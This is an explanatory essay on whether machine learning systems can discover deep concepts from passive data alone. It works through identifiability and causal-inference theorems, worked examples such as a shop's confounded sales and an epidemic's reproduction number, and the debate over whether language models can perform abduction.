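# Can data alone teach a learning system deep concepts in messy domains?

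## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Such programs now write software, predict the structures of proteins and prove mathematical theorems, but researchers disagree about what the programs learn. A program that forecasts well has picked up some regularity in its examples. People who study a subject usually also want the few ideas that explain why the regularity holds and that still apply when circumstances change.

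The usual example of a deep concept comes from astronomy. For about a thousand years, as the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter recounts, Ptolemy's system of circles stacked upon circles predicted the positions of the planets impressively well. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Isaac Newton then derived the ellipses from a law of force that also covers falling apples and the tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats the step from Kepler to Newton as the pattern for what many AI researchers hope their systems will do. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) adds a later step. Newton could not fully explain why the force falls off with the square of the distance. Gauss explained that a field spreading evenly from a point through three-dimensional space thins out at just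 that rate. On this view, a concept is deep to the extent that it explains regularities people previously had to accept as brute facts.

The dispute is over whether a learning system could take such steps from data alone, especially in messy domains like biology and economics, where far more goes on at once than in the solar system.

### How a model learns to predict

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. Something goes in, say the preceding words of a sentence or the last hundred positions of a planet, and a guess at what follows comes out. Freeborn writes the function as f_θ, with θ standing for all the weights together. In training, a computer feeds in an input x for which the record already holds the right answer y, compares the guess with the answer and calculates an error. For numerical predictions a common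 measure is the average squared difference over the n examples:

error(θ) = (1/n) × Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The usual measure of a language model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word, so a confident wrong guess produces a large error. The training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to more examples. The largest models receive billions or trillions of examples. Nobody tells the system which features of the input matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of image networks, whose first layers might learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine simple features into faces.

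When training stops, the weights are all that remains. They contain no list of facts and no equation that anyone could simply read off, and so researchers judge the model by its error on test data, examples that played no part in the training. Low error there rules out the crudest possibility, that the weights amount to a lookup table. Freeborn states the difference in terms of description length. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

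L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

that is, if it takes fewer bits to write down the hypothesis plus whatever it leaves unexplained than to list the data outright. Kepler's ellipses pass easily, and a table of past positions does not.

Low error does not show which regularity a model has learned, because different regularities can predict equally well in familiar cases. A classifier may, for example, recognise cows by the pasture behind them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that the same training procedure can produce many predictors that score equally well on tests but behave very differently in use. It found this problem in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields.

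Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked, and the other from standard training on the finished picture. Each network takes in the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the researchers could draw each neuron's activity as a picture. These pictures looked radically different between the two networks. In the conventionally trained network, the information behind a single idea was scattered in disconnected pieces, and adjusting the weights varied the underlying concepts much less cleanly than in the Picbreeder network. The comparison shows that networks with identical output can have very different internal representations, but a network that draws one picture is very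 different from a language model, and Kumar and colleagues offer the comparison only as an analogy. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports a related gap in language models that infer a concept from demonstrations. They can predict successfully while recovering the concept's defining components badly, although nobody yet knows whether this extends to more complex and open-ended concepts.

### Concepts, maps and ways of looking for them

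A concept is a variable or relation that summarizes many particular facts and that a reasoner can reuse in new reasoning. Price is an everyday example. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) borrow the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that buyers and producers need not understand the complexities of production, because the price condenses that detail into one usable number. Guessing next month's price from this month's is a predictive use of the concept, while designing a carbon tax is a constructive use. It is disputed whether the first ability brings the second.

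Many concepts refer to a latent variable, a quantity that affects the data but does not appear in them. For example, an electricity meter records kilowatt-hours. Whether the family is away on holiday affects every reading but is not recorded, so it is latent.

A learner that goes beyond its data also needs some way to choose among the explanations that fit. Whatever makes it prefer one explanation to another is its inductive bias. Someone who has seen buses at 8.00, 8.10 and 8.20 expects the next at 8.30, although endless other timetables fit those times. Every learner needs such a bias. Vafa and colleagues support this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better than another on average. "Data alone" therefore has to mean data plus a general-purpose method that has a bias but no built-in knowledge of the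 particular domain.

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks. For example, the model behind a chatbot can translate a menu and draft a letter. Researchers hope that such a model contains a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that produce the data. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) divides a world model into observation, state and dynamics. In a taxi driver's world model of a city, these would be the view through the windscreen, the taxi's location, and the knowledge of where each turn leads.

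*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested this by training transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences of turns for taxi rides through Manhattan. The models could plan routes, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the output looked little like the real one, and they concluded that the models had no coherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since overturned that conclusion for the most accurate model by looking inside it.

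Beckmann and colleagues used probes, which are simple tests that try to read a chosen quantity from a model's internal activity. The probes identified the current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also changed the encoded position to a corner next to the taxi's destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's next move in at least one trial was the one that reaches the destination from the new corner. The illegal turns arose when unusual rides weakened the model's signal for its own position, even though its map was good. Bad behaviour can therefore mislead us about what a model has learned, just as good behaviour can. However, a fixed grid of 4,516 intersections is a very tidy domain.

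Vafa and colleagues (2025) use a different method with a confusingly similar name, the inductive bias probe. The experimenter gives the model small new datasets that obey a known set of rules and examines how the model extrapolates from them. The method does not examine the model's internals.

### Dividing up a domain, and seeing the division

The phrase "variable structure" covers two easily confused things: how a domain divides into variables and relations, and whether the data contain enough independent variation to show that division.

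People tend to overlook the work of dividing a domain into parts because somebody has usually done it already. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* remarks that most of the thinking behind the equation 3x + 4 = y went into deciding what x and y stand for. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) recalls a similar old objection that programs built to rediscover scientific results succeed because their makers, with hindsight, gave them only the relevant data, already suitably organised.

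Some learning systems find variables in raw recordings, at least in physics. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that uses video, without prior physics, to work out how many variables are needed to describe a moving physical system and to propose candidates for them. A single pendulum needs two, such as its angle and how fast the angle changes, and a double pendulum, in which one hangs from the end of another, needs four. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that a fluid flowing past a cylinder could be described with three variables instead of the velocity at every point.

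A pendulum is also easy to vary. A schoolchild can change the length of the string, then the weight, then the height of release, and see what each does by itself. If a record contains no such separate changes, a longer record may not help. If a shop cuts its prices only in the weeks when it advertises, nobody can tell from a century of sales figures which of the two brings in the customers. Variables are called identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited supply of it would leave only one answer, apart from harmless relabelling such as degrees for radians. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) shows that hidden concepts can be identifiable from observation alone when the data meet a certain structural condition, and supports this with experiments on five collections of images, including flowers and human faces. Whether the records of cells or economies meet any such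 condition is a separate question.

Cells and economies are densely interlinked domains, meaning that most variables influence many others, so an observer seldom sees one change alone. In rush-hour traffic, for example, closing one lane alters the queues on dozens of other roads. In genetics, the omnigenic model holds that thousands of genes active in a given type of cell can influence a trait. Core genes do so directly, while peripheral genes act through networks of interactions that lead to the core genes, as *DNA-damage-associated protein co-expression network in cardiomyocytes informs on tolerance to genetic variation* explains. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* found such effects of peripheral genes on core genes to be ubiquitous, but the evidence is qualitative and doesn't establish how large the effects are. In an economy, problems can start with the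 choice of variables. Farrell and colleagues mention the central banks that reduced the financial economy to a few key quantities and paid little attention to the housing market, where the 2008 crisis was building.

### Four things that people call data

Passive measurements, such as satellite pictures or DNA sequences, are data that instruments record without anyone intervening in the world. Human text differs because its writers have already done much of the conceptual work. A language model can state Newton's law of gravity because Newton published it. Farrell and colleagues accordingly describe large models as a way to use information that other people have accumulated, and *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) proposes using them to find out which abilities a system can acquire purely through cultural transmission. When a model trained on text displays a concept, that is good evidence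 that the concept can pass from people to machines, but much weaker evidence that the machine could have come up with it.

The results of a learner's own actions are another kind of data. A robot that pushes a cup to see whether it tips is making an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the values it usually takes. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect data of this kind to eventually dwarf the data humans have produced. They also count as experience the feedback from a checker, a program that marks answers right or wrong by fixed rules. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof checker. This feedback differs from the results of an experiment because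 a checker already contains the rules of its domain. Biology has no such program, so someone has to test a new hypothesis in the laboratory.

"Data alone" covers passive measurements and human text, since the learner chooses neither. It excludes the learner's own experiments and the checker. The boundary is not sharp, because a record may include the results of other people's experiments, which give the learner the benefit of interventions it didn't make. Still, much of the dispute depends on where the boundary is drawn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train a model on an enormous record and may then reward it for correct answers in fields such as mathematics and coding. If a system with both kinds of training proves a theorem, that shows what the combination can do, but is little evidence of what the record alone can teach.

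### Where the positions part

One view is that data from a messy domain usually lacks the independent variation needed to identify the underlying variables, so more of the same data will not reveal them. Another is that forming a concept and building with it is a different ability from prediction, and that a system may predict well without it. Zahavy (2026) argues a strong version of this second view in *LLMs can't jump*, claiming that generative AI has mastered induction and is rapidly acquiring deduction but has no mechanism for abduction, the invention of new explanatory hypotheses. Optimists hold that learning to predict enough varied data also produces the concepts. Kumar and colleagues, who are skeptical, call a closely related view "representational optimism", the hope that good internal representations develop on their own as data and computing power grow.

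The two sceptical views are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Better experiments should help an ordinary learner if the problem is in the record, but they may not help if the learner lacks the ability.

The disagreement begins with whether a model must find the underlying law to predict accurately. Planetary orbits are a good test because the right answer is well known. It is harder to tell whether models find the structure of cells, genomes, storms and human behaviour, where the right answer is often unknown. A model that holds a concept may still be unable to use it to develop new ideas, and much of the evidence on this comes from mathematics. Models trained only on old texts allow a more direct test, since researchers can check whether they reach ideas that people had later. Some sceptics blame gaps in the recorded data, so it also matters whether a learner that acts on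 the world can fill those gaps with its own experiments.

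## The case that the record lacks the needed variation

Suppose that the shop from the earlier example, which cuts its prices only in weeks when it advertises, keeps perfect records. Let u be the size of the price cut in a given week, v the amount of advertising and y the extra sales, with

y = a·u + b·v

Suppose extra sales are y = au + bv, where u is the size of the price cut, v is the amount of advertising, and a and b are their separate effects. The manager always increases both together, so in suitable units v = u in every recorded week, and the sales figures fit y = 3u exactly. Every pair with a + b = 3 fits these figures. Price cuts may account for all the extra sales (a = 3, b = 0), advertising may account for all of them (a = 0, b = 3), or advertising may even put customers off (a = 5, b = −2). All three pairs predict next week's sales perfectly if the manager keeps changing both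 together. But if the manager cancels the advertising (v = 0) and cuts prices by 10 units, they predict 30, 0 and 50 extra sales respectively.

A larger model would help no more than a longer record, since the small one already predicts without error.

Sceptics argue that cells and economies resemble this shop on a huge scale. A useful concept has to support predictions about changes that nobody has made yet, such as blocking one protein or raising one tax, and those predictions depend on what each variable contributes separately. A passive record contains only the combinations of variables that happened to occur, and in a densely interlinked domain a great many accounts of the separate contributions fit those combinations. Training depends only on the fit, so it arrives at the right account only by luck or through a bias the learner already had.

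### Variables that almost move together

Real variables seldom move in perfect step. Suppose the manager sometimes forgets the advertisements, so that u and v have a correlation ρ slightly below 1. Unlimited data would now reveal a and b, and the difficulty becomes one of cost. With least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, the variance of the estimate of a is

Var(â) = σ² / (n · Var(u) · (1 − ρ²))

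where σ² is the variance of the random noise in sales and n is the number of weeks. The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in u that v does not duplicate, and only that share carries information about a by itself. At a correlation of 0.99 the variance of the estimate is about 50 times what it would be if the variables were unrelated, and at 0.999 it is about 500 times. The shop can buy the precision back with more weeks, but ten years of records then become 500 years, or 5,000.

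Getting these effects wrong barely reduces the accuracy of predictions. Suppose the true effects are a = 1 and b = 2, but a model estimates a = 3 and b = 0. If u, v and the noise each have a variance of 1 and ρ is 0.999, the mistake raises the average squared error only from 1 to 1.008. A model could therefore be among the best at forecasting sales and still be badly wrong about the effect of advertising.

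So the effects are impossible to separate at ρ = 1, even in principle, while at ρ = 0.999 separating them is possible but may take more data than anyone will ever have. The proof of impossibility therefore doesn't cover a domain whose variables occasionally vary separately, although someone with a fixed record may still be unable to separate the effects in practice.

Something similar holds for language models. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) considers in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The paper starts from an idealised model that has this ability and constructs another that lacks it but whose average prediction error is as close to the first model's as one likes. The difference appears only on prompts so rare that they barely affect the average.

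### What the theorems rule out

The shop's ledger had a column for each variable, but a learner looking for latent variables must also work out what the variables are, which adds a further ambiguity. Suppose two independent abilities, verbal and numerical, determine pupils' test scores, and both follow a normal (Gaussian) bell curve with the same spread. The same pupils could be described by their general ability, (verbal + numerical)/√2, and their verbal leaning, (verbal − numerical)/√2. These new variables are also independent and follow the same bell curves. On a graph the pupils form a round cloud, and the change of variables only rotates it. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that a model can absorb such a rotation into the function that turns latent variables into data. The predicted data stay the same, but changing one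 variable while holding the other fixed now means something different.

This problem disappears if the variables are not Gaussian and the recording mixes them linearly, as when each microphone at a party picks up a weighted sum of several voices. It returns in a worse form if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) recounts Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 proof that infinitely many sets of independent components then fit the same data, if the learner has no further information about the components or the mixing.

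Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version aimed at neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Many researchers had hoped that networks trained without labels would learn "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate tracks one factor, such as an object's colour or position. The theorem shows that for any two or more independent latent variables z, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet changing any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z). Since z and f(z) can give rise to identical data, a method that receives only the data cannot tell them apart, and its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. The proof requires the latent variables to be independent but not to follow bell curves, so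 they could be uniform, for example. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and without the true labels there seemed to be no way to pick out the well-disentangled models. Disentangled models did not appear to need fewer examples to learn further tasks. That result is less helpful to the sceptics, since it gives no sign that missing the true factors is a practical disadvantage.

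Even with the right variables, a learner may be unable to determine what causes what. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, study structural causal models, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and some unobserved noise. Such a model can be used to answer questions on three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers how common headaches are among people who took aspirin, doing covers how common they would be if everyone took it, and imagining covers whether a particular person's headache would have gone away without it. According to the paper's causal hierarchy theorem, the answers on one level almost never determine the answers on the next. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have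 zero probability of being an exception.

For every causal model, without exception, there is another that produces the same observations but different results when someone intervenes. If the variables depend on one another, the proof constructs this second model by letting a single hidden variable drive all of them. The observed pattern stays the same, but intervening on one variable no longer affects the others.

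In one medical example, physicians decide which patients receive a drug, and they choose well. About 90 per cent of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had received it. Giving the drug to everyone would therefore be catastrophic, however good the physicians' own results look.

The theorem covers every possible causal model of the observed variables, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is not a general proof of impossibility. Modest assumptions about the mechanisms often make the answers recoverable. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes two ways researchers justify such assumptions. They may appeal to expert knowledge, which a learner with data alone lacks by definition, or argue that the assumption excludes only a negligible part of the possibilities. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to high-level variables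 that summarise more detailed ones, so moving to broader concepts does not avoid the problem.

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures in bits how much information a record can lack. One construction, at a convenient size, has a master switch and two layers of 20 switches each. The upper switches copy the master. A lower switch is on only if the master and all the upper switches wired to it are on. Whatever the wiring, an observer sees all 41 switches on half the time and all off the other half. There are 20 × 20 = 400 possible wires between the layers, and therefore 2⁴⁰⁰ possible wiring diagrams, and the record, however long, contains no information about which one is real. An experimenter can work out the whole diagram in 20 experiments by forcing off a different upper switch in each and watching long enough to see which lower switches never come on.

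The parts of real systems do not move in such perfect unison, which helps. Emadi shows that the record and the wiring diagram together determine the result of every intervention if every combination of states occurs at least occasionally and the sources of noise are independent. If the diagram is unknown but the record contains no accidental independences, the missing information for 41 variables is at most roughly 165 bits. That is far less than 400 bits, but further observation cannot supply it.

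### How changing conditions bring the answers back

These theorems mostly concern data from a single, unchanging situation. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) uses weather stations to show what a second situation can add. In Austria, altitude and average temperature are correlated, but the correlation alone does not reveal which affects the other. The spread of station altitudes is different in Switzerland, but the temperature at a given altitude is about the same, because the same physics produces it. If the data are instead described as a spread of temperatures and the altitudes found at each temperature, both parts of the description differ between the countries. The paper's more general "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is that a small change in the world usually alters only a few parts of a correct causal description, but many parts of an incorrect one.

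For latent variables, the needed information can come from almost anything recorded alongside the data, such as a time period or a class label. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the latent variables are independent within each condition, that different latent values never produce the same data apart from noise, and that k numbers describe how each variable's distribution depends on the condition. With n latent variables, their theorem requires nk + 1 distinct conditions. Five latent variables whose means and variances both shift (n = 5, k = 2) therefore require 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 conditions. One serves as a baseline, and each of the other ten must differ from it in a way that no combination of the rest reproduces.

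Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five sources and 40 conditions. The recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three standard methods that ignored the conditions failed. But if the variables are Gaussian and only their means shift, the data still can't distinguish the true variables from rotations of them. A record of an economy in which good and bad years only raised and lowered the averages would have this problem.

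Weak variation raises the cost here too, much as it does in the shop. Jiang derives that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

d / (ε²Δ)

where d is the number of latent variables, ε the error one is willing to accept and Δ a measure of how strongly the conditions differ. Halving Δ doubles the amount of data needed, and as Δ approaches zero the amount grows without limit. Jiang's simulations reproduced the effects of d and Δ, but not that of ε. The error should have fallen with the square root of the sample size, and even in the best configuration it barely fell at all. The real cost of training a network to separate the variables may therefore be much higher than the formula suggests.

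Other repairs assume that each change is limited. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) gives a method that finds the whole causal structure with high probability if only a few mechanisms differ between situations. Perry et al. note that learning is impossible if everything may change in any way. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) recovers latent variables when each recorded action affects only a few of them, or when each variable depends on only a few earlier values.

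Some results do not even require conditions to change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* explains that when an effect equals a smooth function of its cause plus independent noise, an equation of the same form usually fails to fit in the opposite direction. Passive data can therefore reveal which variable is the cause, except when the relation is a straight line and the noise is Gaussian. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) identifies hidden categories, and the causal links between them, from a single passive dataset, provided that the links between the hidden categories and the measurements are sparse. It is therefore false that passive data can never reveal hidden causes, and the sceptics need a narrower claim about messy domains.

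### What dense linking breaks

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey of the field, states a general condition for repairs that use changing environments: the model must restrict what may change. Most of the repairs also require links, changes or measurements to be sparse. In a densely interlinked domain, they need a lot of resources or stop working.

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, make it possible to calculate the expense. Their theorem is generous in other ways, since it allows several variables to change at once and does not require anyone to know which ones. To recover the network of links among n latent variables, it asks for

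2n + (number of links) + 1

sufficiently different environments. If 100 latent variables form a simple chain, there are 99 links and the theorem needs 300 environments. If each variable has a link to every other, there are 4,950 links and it needs 5,151. Working out the directions of the arrows takes more again, because the condition for that also counts every trio of mutually linked variables. The chain then needs about 500 environments and the fully linked network about 170,000. These are conditions under which the proof works, so a learner might manage with fewer. But they do show how quickly the demands can grow.

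The variables in the dense network are also less fully separated. Ng and colleagues recover each variable only up to a mixture with those of its causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. In a chain, they recover almost every variable unmixed, but in a fully linked network every cause fits that description, so the last variable in the causal order may remain mixed with the other 99.

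A learner might settle for separating blocks of variables from one another but not the variables inside a block. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes this weaker form of recovery. It would be useful if a cell consists of modules with few links between them, but of little use if the smallest separable block covers most of the cell.

Even in a densely linked system, a change can be confined to one mechanism. A drug that disables one enzyme may disturb thousands of other molecules, but methods that rely on sparse shifts can still use the result because only one mechanism has changed. A fever or a recession is much harder to learn from because it alters many mechanisms together. Experiments can be designed to change only a few mechanisms at a time, but a passive record may not contain such changes.

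Interlinked domains also contain loops, such as wages and prices pushing each other up, but the theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes that there are none. They contain hidden causes that affect several variables at once, too. Emadi shows that such causes can leave a gap that grows with the number of variables, even for someone who has the full causal diagram. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a recent result that requires the record to include a reference condition where the causal influences among the latent variables vanish, but no living cell has such a state.

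### Someone has already chosen what to measure

The theorems take the measurements as given. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) asks where they come from and criticises the "theory-free ideal", the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theory and rely on the data alone. Nobody can measure everything, so someone has to decide what to record, at what magnification and how often, and whether to treat it as a category or a quantity. A person needs some concept of a thing even to count several events as instances of it. Andrews treats these choices and concepts as theory, and concludes that no use of machine learning in science is free of it.

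The main example of success in Andrews's paper is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids. Biologists had noticed that when one amino acid varies between related proteins, certain others far along the chain tend to vary with it, which is a clue that they touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold's developers built on this knowledge by giving the program aligned sequences of related proteins and the known structures of similar ones, along with the sequence whose shape it had to predict.

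*Towards Causal Representation Learning* agrees that the choice of variables to measure reflects a great deal of prior knowledge. Leaving out a variable is a different problem from having too few observations. The central banks that paid little attention to the housing market could not have made up for it by collecting longer series of the quantities they did follow.

An optimist can accept most of this. Human choices go into the design of every camera, but the algorithm of Chen and colleagues still worked out from video how many variables are needed to describe a pendulum. Andrews denies that inferences lie on a scale from more to less theoretical, which seems too strict here because it matters how much help the learner gets. A learner given pixels has much more left to discover than one given the pendulum's angle and speed. Andrews's argument does show that, before crediting a system with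 finding concepts from data alone, we should check how much of those concepts people had already built into the data.

### Whether a preference for simplicity escapes the theorems

The theorems show that several explanations fit the same data, but not that the explanations are equally plausible. A learner biased toward simple explanations will settle on one of them, and it may be the correct one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a learner needs an inductive bias that matches how the data arose. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they add that some models may naturally settle on the true factors, because real data may have structure that the theorem ignores.

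Neural networks do have biases that their test error does not reveal. Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as aaabbb. They then gave the models openings that break this pattern by putting an a after a b. Such openings never occur in the training data, so how a model completes them does not affect its test error. The models still completed 43.7 per cent of the strings with equal numbers of a's and b's. The researchers also trained one model with extra helpful examples and another with misleading ones. Both reached the same test error as the ordinary models, but they obeyed the rule at very different rates. The ordinary models evidently had a useful but unreliable bias.

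There is good reason to expect simplicity to help. The entangled variables in the proof by Locatello and colleagues require an equally contorted function to turn them back into data, and writing that function down takes extra bits. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* connects causes with simplicity through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Two mechanisms count as independent if the shortest description of one does not help to shorten the description of the other. For example, the physics that makes mountain air cold contains no information about where Austrians put their weather stations. In the backward description, both the spread of temperatures and the altitudes found at each temperature depend on where the stations are, so the two parts share information. This gives some reason to expect a learner that looks for the shortest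 description to favor the causal one.

In the shop, however, the answer depends on what "simple" means, and nothing in the record favours one measure of simplicity over another. If the simplest account is the one with the fewest causes, a = 3, b = 0 ties with a = 0, b = 3. If it is the one with the smallest a² + b², the answer is a = b = 1.5, which ordinary training also reaches if it starts from zero. When the manager cancels the advertising and cuts prices by 10 units, this account predicts 15 extra sales, while the other two predict 30 and 0.

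Emadi's switches are a harder case because the simplest explanation, that all 40 switches copy the master and there are no other wires, is usually wrong. It implies that forcing an upper switch off leaves every lower switch with an even chance of being on. If a coin toss decided whether each possible wire exists, this explanation gives the wrong probability for about half of all pairs of switches, and its average error is 1/4. Emadi proves that no learner can do better by observation alone, including the ideal learners of universal induction theory, which weigh every computable explanation by its length.

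Much therefore depends on whether real wiring resembles those coin tosses. If a few short rules generate most of a cell's connections, a learner that prefers short explanations has a chance of finding them in a passive record. If the connections are mostly accidents of evolution, the shortest explanation of the record may leave most of them out.

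## The case that making concepts is a different ability from predicting

Other sceptics think the problem lies in the learner rather than the data. An epidemic illustrates the difference they see between predicting and building with a concept.

Suppose a new disease reaches a town, and health officials count 1, then 4, then 16, then 64 new cases in successive rounds of infection. A program that fits curves continues the series with 256 and 1,024, and for a while it is right. This use of the pattern is predictive because it only continues the same series.

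An epidemiologist would conclude from the same numbers that each patient infects four other people on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. If a share p of the townspeople is immune, that share of the would-be infections reaches people who cannot catch the disease, and each patient infects only R(1 − p) others. The epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1, which happens when

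p > 1 − 1/R

For R = 4, the spread stops once more than 75 per cent of people are immune. The case counts did not show this, since nobody in the town was immune to begin with. The concept can be used to construct other results just as easily. A vaccine that protects nine out of ten recipients has to reach about 83 per cent of the town (0.75/0.9). If people halve their contacts, R falls to 2, and immunity in half the town is enough.

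The growth factor of 4 is plain in the record, so the curve-fitter is not limited by missing variation. But the program does not represent where the 4 comes from, which is each infected person passing the disease to four others who can still catch it. It will therefore forecast 16,384 new cases for the eighth round even if the town has only 10,000 inhabitants.

The comparison favours the epidemiologist, who already knows that the disease passes from person to person and assumes that immune people mix with everyone else. The counts contain neither of these. A program trained on thousands of complete epidemics, in towns with different vaccination rates, might also learn the threshold by predicting. So whether a use is constructive depends on what the learner has already seen. The sceptics' claim is about results that nobody has recorded yet, and about realising that R was worth defining.

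### Einstein's jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases the argument on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. In Zahavy's programming terms, a rule is a function, a case is its input and a result is its output. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get the result. For example, someone who knows that R is 4 can work out that 64 patients will infect 256 people. Induction infers the rule from cases and results, as when someone notices that the counts keep quadrupling. Abduction takes a rule and a surprising result and proposes a case or a new rule that would explain the result. If the disease dies out early in one district, a doctor might suppose that a forgotten outbreak had left most people there immune.

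Zahavy's example of abduction is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory agreed with almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than the theory predicts. Astronomers had attributed this to the pull of an unseen planet, Vulcan. A training algorithm would have had almost no prediction error left to reduce, and adding a planet would have been a far easier fix than rethinking space and time. Most of the evidence for Einstein's theory, such as the bending of starlight near the Sun, came after he published it.

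A conflict between theories bothered Einstein. Newton's gravity acts directly across any distance, while electric and magnetic forces spread through fields. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly do much of the work that followed. It could plausibly flag the conflict, and Zahavy classes proposing a field theory of gravity modeled on electromagnetism as deduction. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, it could plausibly derive the final equations. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they had nearly the right equations but gave them up because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak.

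Zahavy thinks a language model could not have reached the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same moment, so they seem to fall together whatever their weight, as they would on Earth. Zahavy calls this "manipulative abduction", the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for finding hypotheses by handling things, here in imagination. Language models handle only the words of physics, without the sensations behind them, and Zahavy concludes that they are structurally incapable of this step. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that they can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the most likely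 of several known diseases, but thinks they fail when they have to invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

Zahavy's remedy is a simulated world where the learner can act. A video generator shows apples falling because apples fall in the videos it trained on. Genie, another DeepMind system, generates environments that respond to a user's actions. In a physically accurate version, a learner could cut the lift's cable and watch what happens. Zahavy proposes this only for the physical sciences. Mathematics would also need the jump, but with a different kind of simulation.

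### From one case to "structurally incapable"

The core argument is that Einstein made the jump by imagining a bodily experience, and language models cannot make it because they have no bodily experience. This follows only if there is no other way to make the jump, and one historical case cannot establish that.

Even general relativity may have been reachable by another route. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations without Einstein's thought experiment about a falling lift. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as a force carried by a massless particle, and proceeded largely by deduction. His derivation shows that the equations do not depend on imagining a fall. It does not prove that anyone could have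 found them that way first, because Feynman knew what answer he was looking for and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907.

Farmer (2026) argues in *Abduction Without a Body?* that a body may be sufficient for abduction without being necessary. People with bodies created the equations and diagrams of science, but using them does not require a body. If Zahavy means only that scientific ideas must originally come from people with bodies, language models already meet that condition, because they train on what those people wrote.

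Farmer also offers a counterexample. A model received a figure from a paper about the lasting traces that gravitational waves leave behind. It proposed that the mathematics behind the figure was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map matter from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. If this counts as abduction, one success is enough to refute the claim that models can never do it, and Farmer does not claim that it shows anything more. The abduction is modest, because both pieces of mathematics already existed and the model only had to recognise that they matched. But Balani and Panda point out that the equivalence principle may be the same kind of abduction. It identifies the mass that resists acceleration with the mass that gravity pulls on, and physicists already knew both.

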